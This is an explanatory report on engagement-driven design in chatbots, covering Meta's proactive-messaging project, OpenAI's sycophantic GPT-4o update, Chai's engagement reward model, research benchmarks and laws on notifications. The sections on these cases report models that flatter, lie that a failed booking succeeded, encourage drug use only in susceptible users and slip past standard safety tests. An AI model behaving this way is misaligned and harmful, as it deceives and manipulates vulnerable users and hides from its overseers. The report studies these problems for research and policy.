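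Tracking people over time helps show whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. One team followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year, in what it called an exploratory analysis. When the team measured loneliness with a single question, people who increased their use of social chatbots tended to become lonelier afterwards. When it used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore somewhat firmer than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

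HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research covering two years, led by Aalto University in Finland. The research suggests that companions can comfort people at first but may later draw them away from important human relationships. Companions are both appealing and risky because they are always available and ask for nothing in return, although some apps in the audit did plead with users to stay.

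Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* lists a randomised trial in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot and whether the conversations were personal. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so this comparison doesn't show whether heavier use caused those differences. CueZen's finding that people who opened more nudges walked more has the same weakness.

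Legislators considering limits on companion chatbots also have limited evidence to work from. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) lists prolonged conversations and weak ways of ending them among the designs associated with emotional harm. It finds growing evidence that chatbot use correlates with harm, but little evidence so far that particular designs cause harm across the population.

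A companion app could test how its goodbye replies affect users by giving a random half of its adult users neutral goodbyes for six months, keeping the current replies for the other half, and asking both groups about their loneliness, sleep and whether they wished they used the app less. De Freitas and colleagues call for long-term research of this kind, and for studies of adolescents, who make up a large share of companion users and may find it harder to leave when a chatbot begs them to stay.

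## Chatbots that write first: Meta's Project Omni

In July 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta had a project called Omni to train chatbots to message people after a conversation had ended. The chatbots came from AI Studio, a Meta tool that lets anyone design an AI character and chat with it on Instagram, Messenger or WhatsApp.

### A new message for each person

Duolingo's software picks its reminders from a pool of templates, so anyone with access to them can read the harshest reminder a user might get. A language model can write a new message without templates, based on what a person wrote in earlier conversations and on instructions about tone and character.

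Suppose the woman with the piano app had told its chatbot that her piece was for her father's birthday in June, that she was struggling with the left-hand part, and that her father was ill. A template could remind her of the birthday. A language model could offer her an easier exercise for the left hand, or point out that her father may not have many birthdays left. Both of the model's messages would draw on what she told the chatbot, and no employee would have read either before she did.

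This also makes messages harder to test. After sending a million reminders, Duolingo can tell whether a template is slightly better or just got lucky, but a message written for one person goes out only once. A company can still test which of two models, or two sets of instructions, gets more replies, but the test wouldn't show why. The messages that get more replies might be more helpful, or they might make people feel worse about not answering.

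### Omni's rules and reviewers

The project guidelines, quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, state that Omni should be useful to people and "ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention". The word "ultimately" suggests that providing value was a means to retention. But a Meta spokesperson said the messages would let people "engage in more meaningful conversations", according to heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request*.

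Engadget and The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention* describe four main rules:

- The user must have started the conversation.
- The user must have sent at least five messages within 14 days.
- The chatbot may send one follow-up, and it stops if the user ignores it.
- The chatbot must stay positive and avoid controversial or emotional topics unless the user has raised them.

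Freelancers working through Alignerr, a company that supplies people to rate and correct AI output, checked whether messages met these standards. They used a Meta tool called SRT to simulate conversations, judge the follow-up messages and improve their wording. The best messages referred to concrete details from earlier chats, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta trains AI bots that initiate conversations themselves* (2025).

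In one sample message, a film-themed chatbot called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" wrote to "see if you've discovered any new favorite soundtracks or composers recently" and offered recommendations for a movie night. The message is weak by the project's own standard, because it would suit anyone who had ever discussed film music. It also gives the user nothing unless they reply. A message saying that a film they had asked about was showing nearby on Thursday would be useful even if they never answered.

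The freelancers could judge whether a message was friendly and in character, but because they were playing the user, they couldn't tell whether a real user would be glad to get it. Meta has not published figures on how many people replied or what they thought of the messages.

### What the rules prevent and what they allow

The first two rules stop characters from writing to strangers or to people who have sent only one message. But five messages is a low threshold. The simulated user in the farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues would have become eligible for a follow-up by saying goodbye, which was its fifth message. Someone who starts a chat also has not necessarily agreed to hear from the chatbot the next week.

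Accounts of the 14-day limit differ. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) describes it as five messages within the last 14 days, so someone who chats every evening would always be eligible for a follow-up. According to heise online, a follow-up has to arrive within 14 days of the user starting a conversation. Either way, Meta gave its own characters far longer than it gives other companies' chatbots. Chatfuel, which sells chatbot software to businesses, tells customers that Instagram allows them 24 hours to reply after a person's last message.

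Stopping after one ignored message is the strongest of the four rules because the user doesn't have to find a setting, explain anything or give anything up. Duolingo has a similar rule, but it takes effect only after several days of silence.

However, the published descriptions apply the limit to each chatbot separately, so someone who has tried eight characters could presumably get eight follow-ups before ignoring any of them twice. It is also unclear what counts as a response. If "not now" counts, a chatbot could keep messaging someone who has politely refused.

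A limit of one message also gives the company a reason to make that message hard to ignore. A direct question from a named character works well because many people feel rude leaving it unanswered.

The rule on emotional topics stops a character from bringing up grief or illness unless the user already has, but this exception is wide. Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024) suggests creating characters for people who want "a space to just vent or get support". Almost everything such a person discusses with the character would fall under the exception.

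Removing the exception wouldn't be a good solution. Someone who was nervous about a job interview may be pleased to be asked how it went, and a character that knew about a bereavement but asked about soundtracks would seem callous. But a person may want to discuss something at midnight and not want it to appear on their phone in a meeting the next morning. The reported rules cover the subject of a message but not when it arrives or who else might see it.

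### What the chatbot remembers

AI Studio characters have long-term memory by default. The handbook lists one command that shows what a character has saved and another that deletes it, but these help only users who know about them.

*Meta AI*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises parents, describes how a chatbot's memory can go wrong. Testers used an account registered to a teenager. Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, saved that the user was "starving all the time", wanted to do a cleanse and was down to 81 pounds (37 kg), but not that she loved her sister or liked history. In later chats, it repeatedly brought up the weight-loss details.

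The testers had deliberately raised sensitive subjects, so the saved details were bound to be darker than most people's. They also tested conversations they had started themselves, not follow-up messages. But Omni's rules might not have prevented the same problem. The user had brought up weight first, and a cheerful message asking how the diet was going would be both positive and personal.

Other people may also see what users tell a chatbot. Fortune (2025) reported that four contract workers, hired by Meta through Alignerr and a similar platform, told Business Insider they saw unredacted personal data more often on Meta's projects than on comparable work for other companies. Users had given Meta's AI their real names, phone numbers and email addresses.

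### From Instagram characters to Muse

In July 2025, Meta confirmed that it was testing follow-up messages but would not say which features were already public. By October, Instagram's characters were sometimes messaging users first "throughout the day", according to a New York Times article that the Oman Observer republished as *Instagram unveils parental control for AI chatbots*. That could mean that several characters each sent one message, or that the rule was looser than Omni's.

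The reported rules did not include a minimum age. Instagram listed chats with characters alongside chats with people, and one character told a Common Sense tester posing as a teenager that it had seen her "in the hallway". A teenager could easily mistake a follow-up from that character for a message from a classmate.

Meta eventually dealt with this by removing teenagers' access to AI characters. In January 2026 it announced a worldwide suspension while it built a new version for them, according to Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026). Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* confirms that under-18s can now chat only with Meta AI. Removing access protects children much better than a rule about tone, provided Meta knows how old they are.

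For adults, the feature's status is less clear. In August 2026, Meta stopped letting people create or edit characters, according to an update to its original AI Studio announcement (Meta, 2024). Existing characters stay active and are moving to a newer model. The update doesn't mention follow-ups, so those characters may still send them. Users can mute a character's future messages, according to an Instagram help page. That is an improvement on Meta's earlier set of 28 AI characters, which it switched off at the start of 2025 after a bug prevented some people from blocking them.

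In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, another product that messages people unprompted. Muse is an agent that can book travel, fill in forms and send emails as well as chat. According to Meta (2026), it keeps working after a person closes the app, and contacts them when something changes or when it needs approval, for instance before buying something. It also makes unprompted suggestions based on what it remembers, including details the person mentioned only once.

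### Who starts the contact, and who can stop it

ChatGPT's Pulse feature is more like a morning newspaper. OpenAI launched it in September 2025 for subscribers to its most expensive personal plan. At launch, Pulse researched topics overnight based on a person's past chats and feedback, then presented the results the next day as a short set of cards. People could also connect their email and calendar.

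Companion apps also write to users first. SiliconANGLE says Character.AI and Replika have experimented with this. AI tutors can do it too, either during a lesson, like the tutor for handwritten maths, or by text message, like the chatbot at Georgia State University.

| System | Who switches it on | What triggers a message | How it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni's characters | Meta, once the user has sent enough messages | An earlier conversation | The user ignores one message or mutes the character |
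| Muse | The user, who also chooses which accounts to connect | A change in a task, a need for approval, or something Muse remembers | The user makes it less proactive or disconnects a service |
| Pulse, at launch | The subscriber, with ChatGPT's memory on | A new day | The user switches it off in the settings |
| Companion apps | The company, once the user allows notifications | Usually time away from the app | The user turns notifications off |
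| AI tutors | Usually a school, university or research team | The learner's work or a course deadline | The lesson ends or the student opts out |

Pulse's fixed schedule has an advantage over the 11 p.m. piano reminder, because a briefing that comes every morning can't be timed for the hour when someone is lonely. The briefing still gives people a reason to open ChatGPT every day. The maths tutor writes only while the learner is working, so its messages can't bring anyone back to the app.

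Muse gives users the most detailed control. They can adjust how proactive it is, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026). At Douyin, only the engineers can make that kind of adjustment. But many people never change default settings, so Muse's initial setting matters a lot.

Companion apps give users the least control if the only way to stop unwanted messages is to turn off all notifications. Users who like getting replies from a companion would then lose notifications of those replies too.

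### When an unprompted message helps

The best argument for assistants that write first is that people can't ask about something they have forgotten or don't know. In one of Meta's examples, Muse remembers friends' dietary restrictions before sending them invitations to a dinner party. If the host has forgotten that a guest is allergic to nuts, a chatbot that only answers questions won't bring it up. Similarly, beginners working with a tutor may not know what to ask.

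Some help is also useful only at the right time. A message about a cancelled train helps before the person leaves for the station, but not an hour later. Older notification systems can send such alerts, but only for events their designers anticipated. A language model can detect that the cancellation affects a dinner the person mentioned last week.

The argument for messages that only offer company is weaker. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended AI companions on a podcast by saying that "people just don't have as much connection as they want". A friendly question might brighten an evening for someone who rarely hears from anyone. But the Maestro asks about new composers without any interest in the answer, and research hasn't established that companion chatbots make lonely people better off over time.

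Help can also be hard to distinguish from advertising. If people link Muse to Ticketmaster or the restaurant-booking service OpenTable, it can tell them about tickets or tables it predicts they would like and book them with one click, according to Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel*. This is a favour to someone who has been waiting months for a band to tour, but for someone trying to save money it is much like a lunchtime message from Uber Eats, except that the software has far more information about what tempts them.

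A company can also profit from what people reveal when they reply. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with Meta AI to choose advertisements and recommendations, and people can opt out only by not using the assistant, according to *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* (Roytburg, 2025). Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Roytburg that the next concern is whether chatbots will start nudging people to disclose things that make them easier to target. Bender did not offer evidence that this was happening, but even a friendly question about someone's favourite composers collects information about their tastes.

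Meta has promised to keep Muse separate from this business and does not share Muse conversations with its advertising systems. People can tell Muse to forget specific things. According to a WIRED report cited by TechRepublic, Meta acknowledges that it could technically access the data, although its policy forbids this. It plans a version later this year that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds.

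## ChatGPT and models trained on what brings users back

A chatbot can bring people back without sending notifications, because its ordinary answers affect whether they return. Companies can build this effect into a model in several ways.

Developers can train a model on users' ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this works in ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, software scores them using reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. Some can come from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

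A company can also A/B test several versions of a model on users and release the one that people come back to most. If the versions happen to differ in how much they flatter people, and flattery brings people back, the company will tend to release a more flattering model, even if the training itself didn't reward return visits.

The most direct method is to train a second model to predict whether a user will keep chatting, and use its predictions to choose the chatbot's replies. Researchers at the companion app Chai described this method in 2023.

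These methods change the chatbot's answers, including those to people who came for help with a tax form or a divorce, while Duolingo's algorithm changes only the wording of a reminder that users can mute.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI used both ratings and A/B tests to prepare an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, and users immediately complained of absurd flattery. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

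OpenAI acknowledged behaviour more worrying than flattery: the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday night, the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed.

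OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People can rate an answer within seconds, long before they know whether it was any good. Someone who is told that their business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up and regret that rating only after leaving their job.

OpenAI said only that it looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns" in its A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had started tracking use systematically in early 2023, which some colleagues found controversial. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

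OpenAI also had staff talk to each new model before its release, which it called a "vibe check". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI, by contrast, said nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, although some testers felt the model was "slightly off". In both accounts, the company released HH because the A/B tests looked good.

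The HH episode shows that a version can do well on both ratings and return visits while behaving in a way the company considers unacceptable. It doesn't prove that flattery brought people back, because the employees did not say how much HH raised return visits, and HH differed from earlier versions in other ways, such as its memory.

It is less obvious why people in the A/B test liked a model that so many others mocked. Perhaps users soon tire of flattery, as participants in the Oxford experiment did of relationship-seeking, or find it irritating when they see that the model flatters everyone else too.

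### Harm that an average hides

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, the version from late March, which was also sycophantic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had this problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, since some of its 800 million weekly users would have had one anyway. But some of its answers were clearly dangerous for someone in a crisis. It told one accountant that he was living in a computer simulation.

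OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations with a newer model, GPT-5. It estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

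An ordinary A/B test could easily miss harm to such a small group. If 10,000 people tried a new version, about seven would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, at the rate OpenAI found. Even if the new version made all seven much worse, the average rating would hardly change. If they began talking to ChatGPT every day as a result, the test would record seven more daily users.

### What OpenAI changed

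In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. The promise to block launches is the most important because it could have stopped HH, but it still depends on someone at the company deciding that a vague worry matters more than a good growth figure.

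Testing for sycophancy was not a new idea. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also found it much improved, though it still responded poorly to people who said they felt addicted to chatbots.

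Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company began letting people choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "quirky". That month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. A memo linked from the announcement set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

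Fixing errors also brings people back, so a growth target doesn't have to make a chatbot worse. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at return visits "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

OpenAI has also said that it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. This is a sensible rule for an assistant, because someone who gets a good answer in 30 seconds is better off than someone who needs half an hour. But the rule would not have stopped HH, which did well on return visits. People may come back because yesterday's answer solved a problem, or because ChatGPT gives them extravagant praise that they get from nobody else.

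### How Chai selected replies

Chai used engagement much more directly than OpenAI did. In Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, the aim was explicitly to make chatbots more engaging and keep users for longer. The chatbot was GPT-J, a fairly small language model that the team had trained further on novels, because standard conversation data made it bland. The method worked in three steps:

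1. The team labelled millions of the chatbot's past replies. In the simplest version, a reply got a 1 if the user wrote back and a 0 if the conversation ended there.
2. They trained a second, smaller model to predict this label from the recent conversation. This is called a reward model.
3. Whenever a user wrote something, the chatbot generated four possible replies, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

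Suppose a user writes, "I should get some sleep." The chatbot generates four possible replies, and the reward model predicts that 10% of people would write back to "Sleep well!", 15% to "Talk tomorrow", 40% to "Do you have to?" and 60% to "Wait, there's something I haven't told you." The app sends the last one. This can happen without anyone at the company writing a rule about goodbyes, because a friendly farewell usually ends the conversation and so usually gets a 0.

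Irvine and colleagues did not study farewells, so the example only shows what their method would tend to reward. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues about two years later, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that used them, but it may have changed its method by then.

In a 30-day test on new users, the team compared three reward models with a version of the chatbot that had none.

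| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 100 out of 1,000 people would have returned on day 30 anyway, the best version would bring back about 130. That increase of about 30% is far larger than Duolingo's 2% rise in day-7 retention among new users, probably because the reward model affects every reply, while Duolingo's algorithm affects one message a day.

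The reward model that produced the longest conversations increased retention the least. Choosing replies that people were unlikely to ask to replace hardly lengthened conversations, but it brought back about twice as many extra users. The margins of error are around 4.5 percentage points, so this difference is probably real. Asking for a different reply clearly shows dissatisfaction, whereas a person may keep writing because they are enjoying themselves, arguing or trying to leave.

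So some engagement signals are better than others, even for the company. But Irvine and colleagues assume that people who talk longer and return more often are having a better time, and did not measure whether users were happier, lonelier or more dependent after a month. Conversation length also responds to things that have little to do with what the chatbot says. Delaying each reply by one second made conversations 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

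Each tenfold increase in the number of labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the method's gain in conversation length. A popular app gets these labels for free, because every conversation eventually ends and its last reply can then be identified.

### Models that learned to target susceptible users

Chai's chatbot did not itself learn from the scores. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model learns from users' ratings. They used simulated users because repeating such training on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical.

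The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model answered thousands of simulated users, and another language model supplied each user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made the well-rated answers more likely.

In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs or stealing. When the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to give it.

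Most real people would not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only 2% of users rewarded this. The model learned to encourage drug use in those users and still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Suppose 98 of a model's 100 users give a thumbs-up to sound advice and the other two give one to encouragement. The model gets 98 thumbs-up if it gives everyone sound advice, and two if it encourages everyone. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can give each the response it prefers and get all 100.

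The model could tell which users were susceptible because each conversation came with background information, which portrayed those users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The researchers report that the exact cue did not matter. A real chatbot with a long memory could find many cues, such as how often someone asks for reassurance.

Mixing ordinary safety data into each round of training had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting, the model being trained stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk people out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

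Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. These tests use ordinary questions, and the model behaved well with ordinary users.

These experiments show what training on ratings can produce, but not how common those results are. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers and could not test whether real people would do the same. The training also rewarded models for good ratings within one or two exchanges, rather than for return visits. But Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in larger models from Google, and cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people rating them.

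OpenAI's update, HH, came five months later. As in the experiment, ratings were part of the reward and the usual test results looked fine. But HH flattered everyone, so complaints came within hours. If it had flattered only the most susceptible 2%, few people would have joked about it, and those affected might well have been the last to complain.

### Testing models for retention-seeking behaviour

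Outsiders usually can't see how a company trained its model, but they can test how it behaves. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an early attempt, tested 14 models with 660 messages designed to elicit six kinds of dark pattern, and other language models judged the replies. One category, "user retention", covers attempts to create a sense of friendship, especially when they misrepresent what a chatbot is.

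On average, 77% of replies in this category showed the pattern, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. These models are now old. The messages were meant to provoke the behaviour, so the figures don't measure how often it occurred in normal use. The category also measures friendliness, and nobody checked whether such replies made people stay.

In October 2026, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues published a much larger test with newer models, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They tested ten models for 809 good and bad behaviours. For each behaviour, they created three scenarios, each with one version for a teenage user and one for an adult. A language model played the user for up to six turns, and another judged whether the behaviour had occurred.

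One test checked whether models avoid messages that might invite the user to continue or come back. Ten models were tested in six conversations each, and one of the 60 conversations passed (1.7%). Models avoided pet names and terms of endearment in 13.3% of conversations designed to test for them, and excessive flattery in 36.7%.

The near-total failure on inviting further conversation probably reflects a broad definition as well as bad behaviour. The definition might cover "Let me know how the interview goes" or an offer to explain a point in more detail, both of which are very different from the teasers that Joshi and colleagues found in ChatGPT.

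Experts who reviewed a sample of the conversations judged that the simulated users put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71% of them. In one case, a user who felt unheard by a sister kept asking Gemini 3.7 Flash whether it understood them better. Gemini at first explained the difference between an AI's responses and human understanding. Under further pressure, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

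Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that their failure rates do not estimate how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. They also tested models through programming interfaces, without the instructions and safeguards that companies add to their apps. The automated judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83% of the cases they reviewed, which is good, but its results for any single behaviour could still be wrong.

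Comparisons between models are more informative, because every model faced the same scenarios. On harmful behaviours related to social relationships, the models' pass rates ranged from 17.3% to 83.3%. A gap that wide suggests companies can do a lot to reduce these behaviours if they choose to. On a set of 12 behaviours that could foster emotional dependence, the average pass rate was 35%, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5, reached 59.7%. Across the whole benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest for avoiding harmful behaviour, at 68.4%.

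The models also passed 93.3% of the conversations that tested whether they helped users set protective boundaries and confide in people they trust, both of which reduce dependence. A chatbot can therefore encourage someone to turn to a friend for support and, in the same conversation, invite them to come back and talk about it.

Overall, models were slightly better at avoiding harmful behaviour with teenagers than with adults. But they were less likely to give teenagers emotional support without also claiming affection or exclusive availability. The gap was 20 percentage points, though that is only six conversations out of 30.

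None of this measures what happens to real users, as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge. Six turns are far too few to show a habit that develops over months.

### Break reminders

ChatGPT now suggests taking a break during long sessions, and some laws require chatbots to give reminders. OpenAI has a particular reason to encourage breaks, because it acknowledges that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. A break might help with this if the person then starts a new conversation, but perhaps not if they return to the old one.

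404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* points out that the pop-up's only alternative to "keep chatting" is "this was helpful", with no button for someone who did not find the reminder helpful or who is leaving for another reason. Clicks on "this was helpful" are a poor measure of whether the reminder works because people may click it just to close the pop-up. A plain "End chat" button would be clearer and would give OpenAI better data.

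OpenAI could test whether the break reminder works by showing it to a random half of the people whose sessions pass a certain length, then comparing how soon each group stops and how they feel about their use a few weeks later. The reminder might have a modest, temporary effect, like the phone-use notifications in Sarker and colleagues' experiment, but it interrupts people mid-conversation, when they may be more inclined to dismiss it.

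### Warnings during a conversation

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool that warns users when a chatbot's reply seems manipulative, which a reminder about time doesn't do. The tool reads the conversation as it happens, and an animated dog gives the warning. It runs separately from the chatbot, so users don't have to rely on the chatbot's maker to report its own faults.

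In the experiment, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. The researchers had planned for the chatbot to manipulate people at certain points in each conversation, for example by flattering them or favouring one brand. They then measured how often people followed the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards.

People without the tool followed 71.7% of these recommendations, while people who got a warning at the moment of manipulation followed 53.7%. Those who also had to write a response when warned followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other two rates. Explaining the tactics to people beforehand did not significantly reduce the rate.

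The immediate warnings changed what people did without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. They flagged flattery in only 4% of cases, and it had the highest compliance rate, at 77%. This may help explain why OpenAI's A/B tests favoured HH, since people who don't notice flattery won't rate a reply lower for it.

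An 18-point reduction is large for such a simple warning, but each group had only about 30 people, and they used the tool for just two tasks. Repeated warnings often lose their effect, as Duolingo's reminders do. The tool also covers all six of DarkBench's categories except user retention, so the experiment doesn't show that a warning would help someone end a conversation that a chatbot is trying to prolong.

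The people who would benefit most from such a tool may be the least likely to use it. Someone who believes ChatGPT understands them better than anyone else has little reason to install software that warns against it.

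## Laws that limit prompts and addictive design

Some legislators have started to restrict companies instead of relying on users to protect themselves. The narrowest laws ban apps from notifying children during set hours. Others cover the whole design of a platform, manipulation by AI in any product, or companion chatbots.

### Quiet hours for children

California's SB 976, signed in September 2024, bars covered services from sending minors notifications without a parent's consent between midnight and 6 a.m., and between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. on weekdays from September to May. It also restricts "addictive feeds" and, by default, limits minors' use of them to one hour a day.

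In the federal appeals ruling *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Nelson (2025) explains that the law defines an addictive feed as one that selects or ranks other users' posts based on information about the person or their device. Nobody has to show that the feed causes addiction for the law to apply. The law covers social media platforms and any other service that offers such a feed as "a significant part" of what it does.

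NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, sued to stop the law. In its complaint, NetChoice (2024) argued that the notification limits restrict both what minors may read and what websites may say to them. Judge Edward Davila of the Northern District of California largely agreed on this point. He blocked the notification limits while the case continued, in his *Order Granting in Part & Den. in Part Mot. for Preliminary Injunction* (2024).

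Davila applied "intermediate scrutiny", the test for laws that restrict speech without regard to its content. The state must show that the law serves an important interest and burdens speech no more than necessary. Davila accepted that protecting children's health is important and that California had evidence that social media can harm them. But he found the law "extremely underinclusive". It would let ESPN, a sports site, tell a child at 2 a.m. that their team had won a championship but stop Facebook from sending the same news, even though either message could wake the child.

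Davila acknowledged that Facebook's notification might be more disruptive than ESPN's, but California had offered no evidence of this. The state could perhaps have shown that social networks send more notifications, or that their software times them for when each child is most likely to respond. A different law could require children's phones to silence all but urgent alerts at night by default. That would treat ESPN and Facebook alike, but it would also restrict much more speech.

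California did not appeal this part of the ruling. The California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in May, still describes the notification limits as applying from 1 January 2027. A preliminary injunction lasts only until the court decides the case, so the limits could come back, but the notice doesn't explain how they would apply in the meantime.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act takes effect on 25 January 2027. According to the New York State Senate's *Overnight notifications*, a covered platform may not send minors notifications "concerning an addictive feed" between midnight and 6 a.m. Eastern time without verified parental consent. The act sets no limit during school hours. Its wording is narrower than California's and may not cover a warning that a child's streak with a friend is about to end.

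New York's attorney general released final rules in July 2026, which Common Sense Media and other child-safety groups strongly supported. *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026) reports that NetChoice is asking a federal judge to block the limits on feeds and overnight alerts before they take effect. The ESPN objection applies to New York's law too, since a sports site could still send a child alerts overnight. But Davila's ruling doesn't bind a court in New York, and the state can try to supply the evidence that California lacked.

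In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a restriction that would have covered more kinds of app, including children's learning apps with no social feed. It would have limited companies' use of under-13s' contact details and device identifiers, without parental consent, to send notifications encouraging the children to use a service more. The Commission left the restriction out of its final rule in 2025.

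### The European Union and TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms accessible to minors to provide them with a high level of privacy, safety and security. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission recommends that platforms turn off push notifications, autoplay and communication streaks by default for minors. It also recommends keeping notifications off during children's main sleeping hours, adjusted for age. Adjusting the hours is more sensible than starting at midnight for everyone, because a 12-year-old usually needs to be asleep well before then. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply with the Act.

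In February 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design broke the Act. The addictive features it listed included push notifications, infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. It also found that TikTok had failed to assess the risk properly and had disregarded possible signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it.

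A high figure for either measure would normally count as good engagement, and it would not prove compulsion. But the Commission's approach would require a platform to investigate it as a possible sign of harm.

The Commission suggested that TikTok could disable infinite scroll after a while, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommendation system. None of these suggestions dealt specifically with notifications. TikTok rejected the findings, which were preliminary and gave it a chance to respond. If the Commission makes a final decision against TikTok, it could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

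An earlier case was much simpler. In 2024 TikTok Lite, a smaller version of the app, offered users points for tasks such as watching videos and liking posts. The Commission opened proceedings in April, and 105 days later, in August, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU. Removing a separate rewards programme is much easier than deciding how many notifications or how much personalisation is too much.

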